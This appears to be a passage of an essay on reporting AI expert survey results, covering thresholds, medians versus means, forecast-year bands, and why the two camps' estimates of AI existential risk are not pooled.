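The simplest remedy is to publish a table of how many people gave each answer, including 0%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Readers could then see the heaping and apply whichever pooling rule they prefer. The share of respondents whose answers exceed a few fixed thresholds, such as 1%, 10% and 25%, is easier to quote and to compare between years. The survey team should choose the thresholds before seeing the results and state whether each share counts answers of "at least 10%" or "more than 10%", for example.

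For dates, Adamczewski recommends drawing the middle half of respondents as a shaded band around the pooled curve. In a short summary, he would give the years with a 20% and an 80% chance (2048 and 2103) instead of the year with a 50% chance. He admits that even a longer summary of what "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since no expert answered a question about either of those years. He also suggests checking the raw answers before fitting any curves. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%.

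Even in a sentence or two, a team can report both the median and the mean and explain why one comes first. For the general extinction question in 2023, it could have written: "Half of the 1,321 researchers put the probability at 5% or less. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much larger answers, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%." The median comes first because the sentence describes a typical researcher. Choosing the headline figure before the data come in would prevent a team from picking the more striking one.

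When opinion splits into two camps, there is a good case for not pooling the answers. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. The mean is 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%, neither of which is close to what either group believes. With individual answers, the median would depend mostly on which camp had more members in the sample. A pooled figure would also hide the reasons for the split. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Further evidence on those points might narrow the gap, but a report that gave only the pooled 12.6% would give readers no reason to look for it.

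A government can often act on the two camps' estimates without combining them. A safety measure that is justified at any risk above 0.05% is justified on either estimate, and one that is justified only above 30% is justified on neither. The government needs to decide how much weight each camp deserves only for measures in between, such as one justified at any risk above 5%. It can then set the weights openly, instead of letting them depend on how many people from each camp answered an email.
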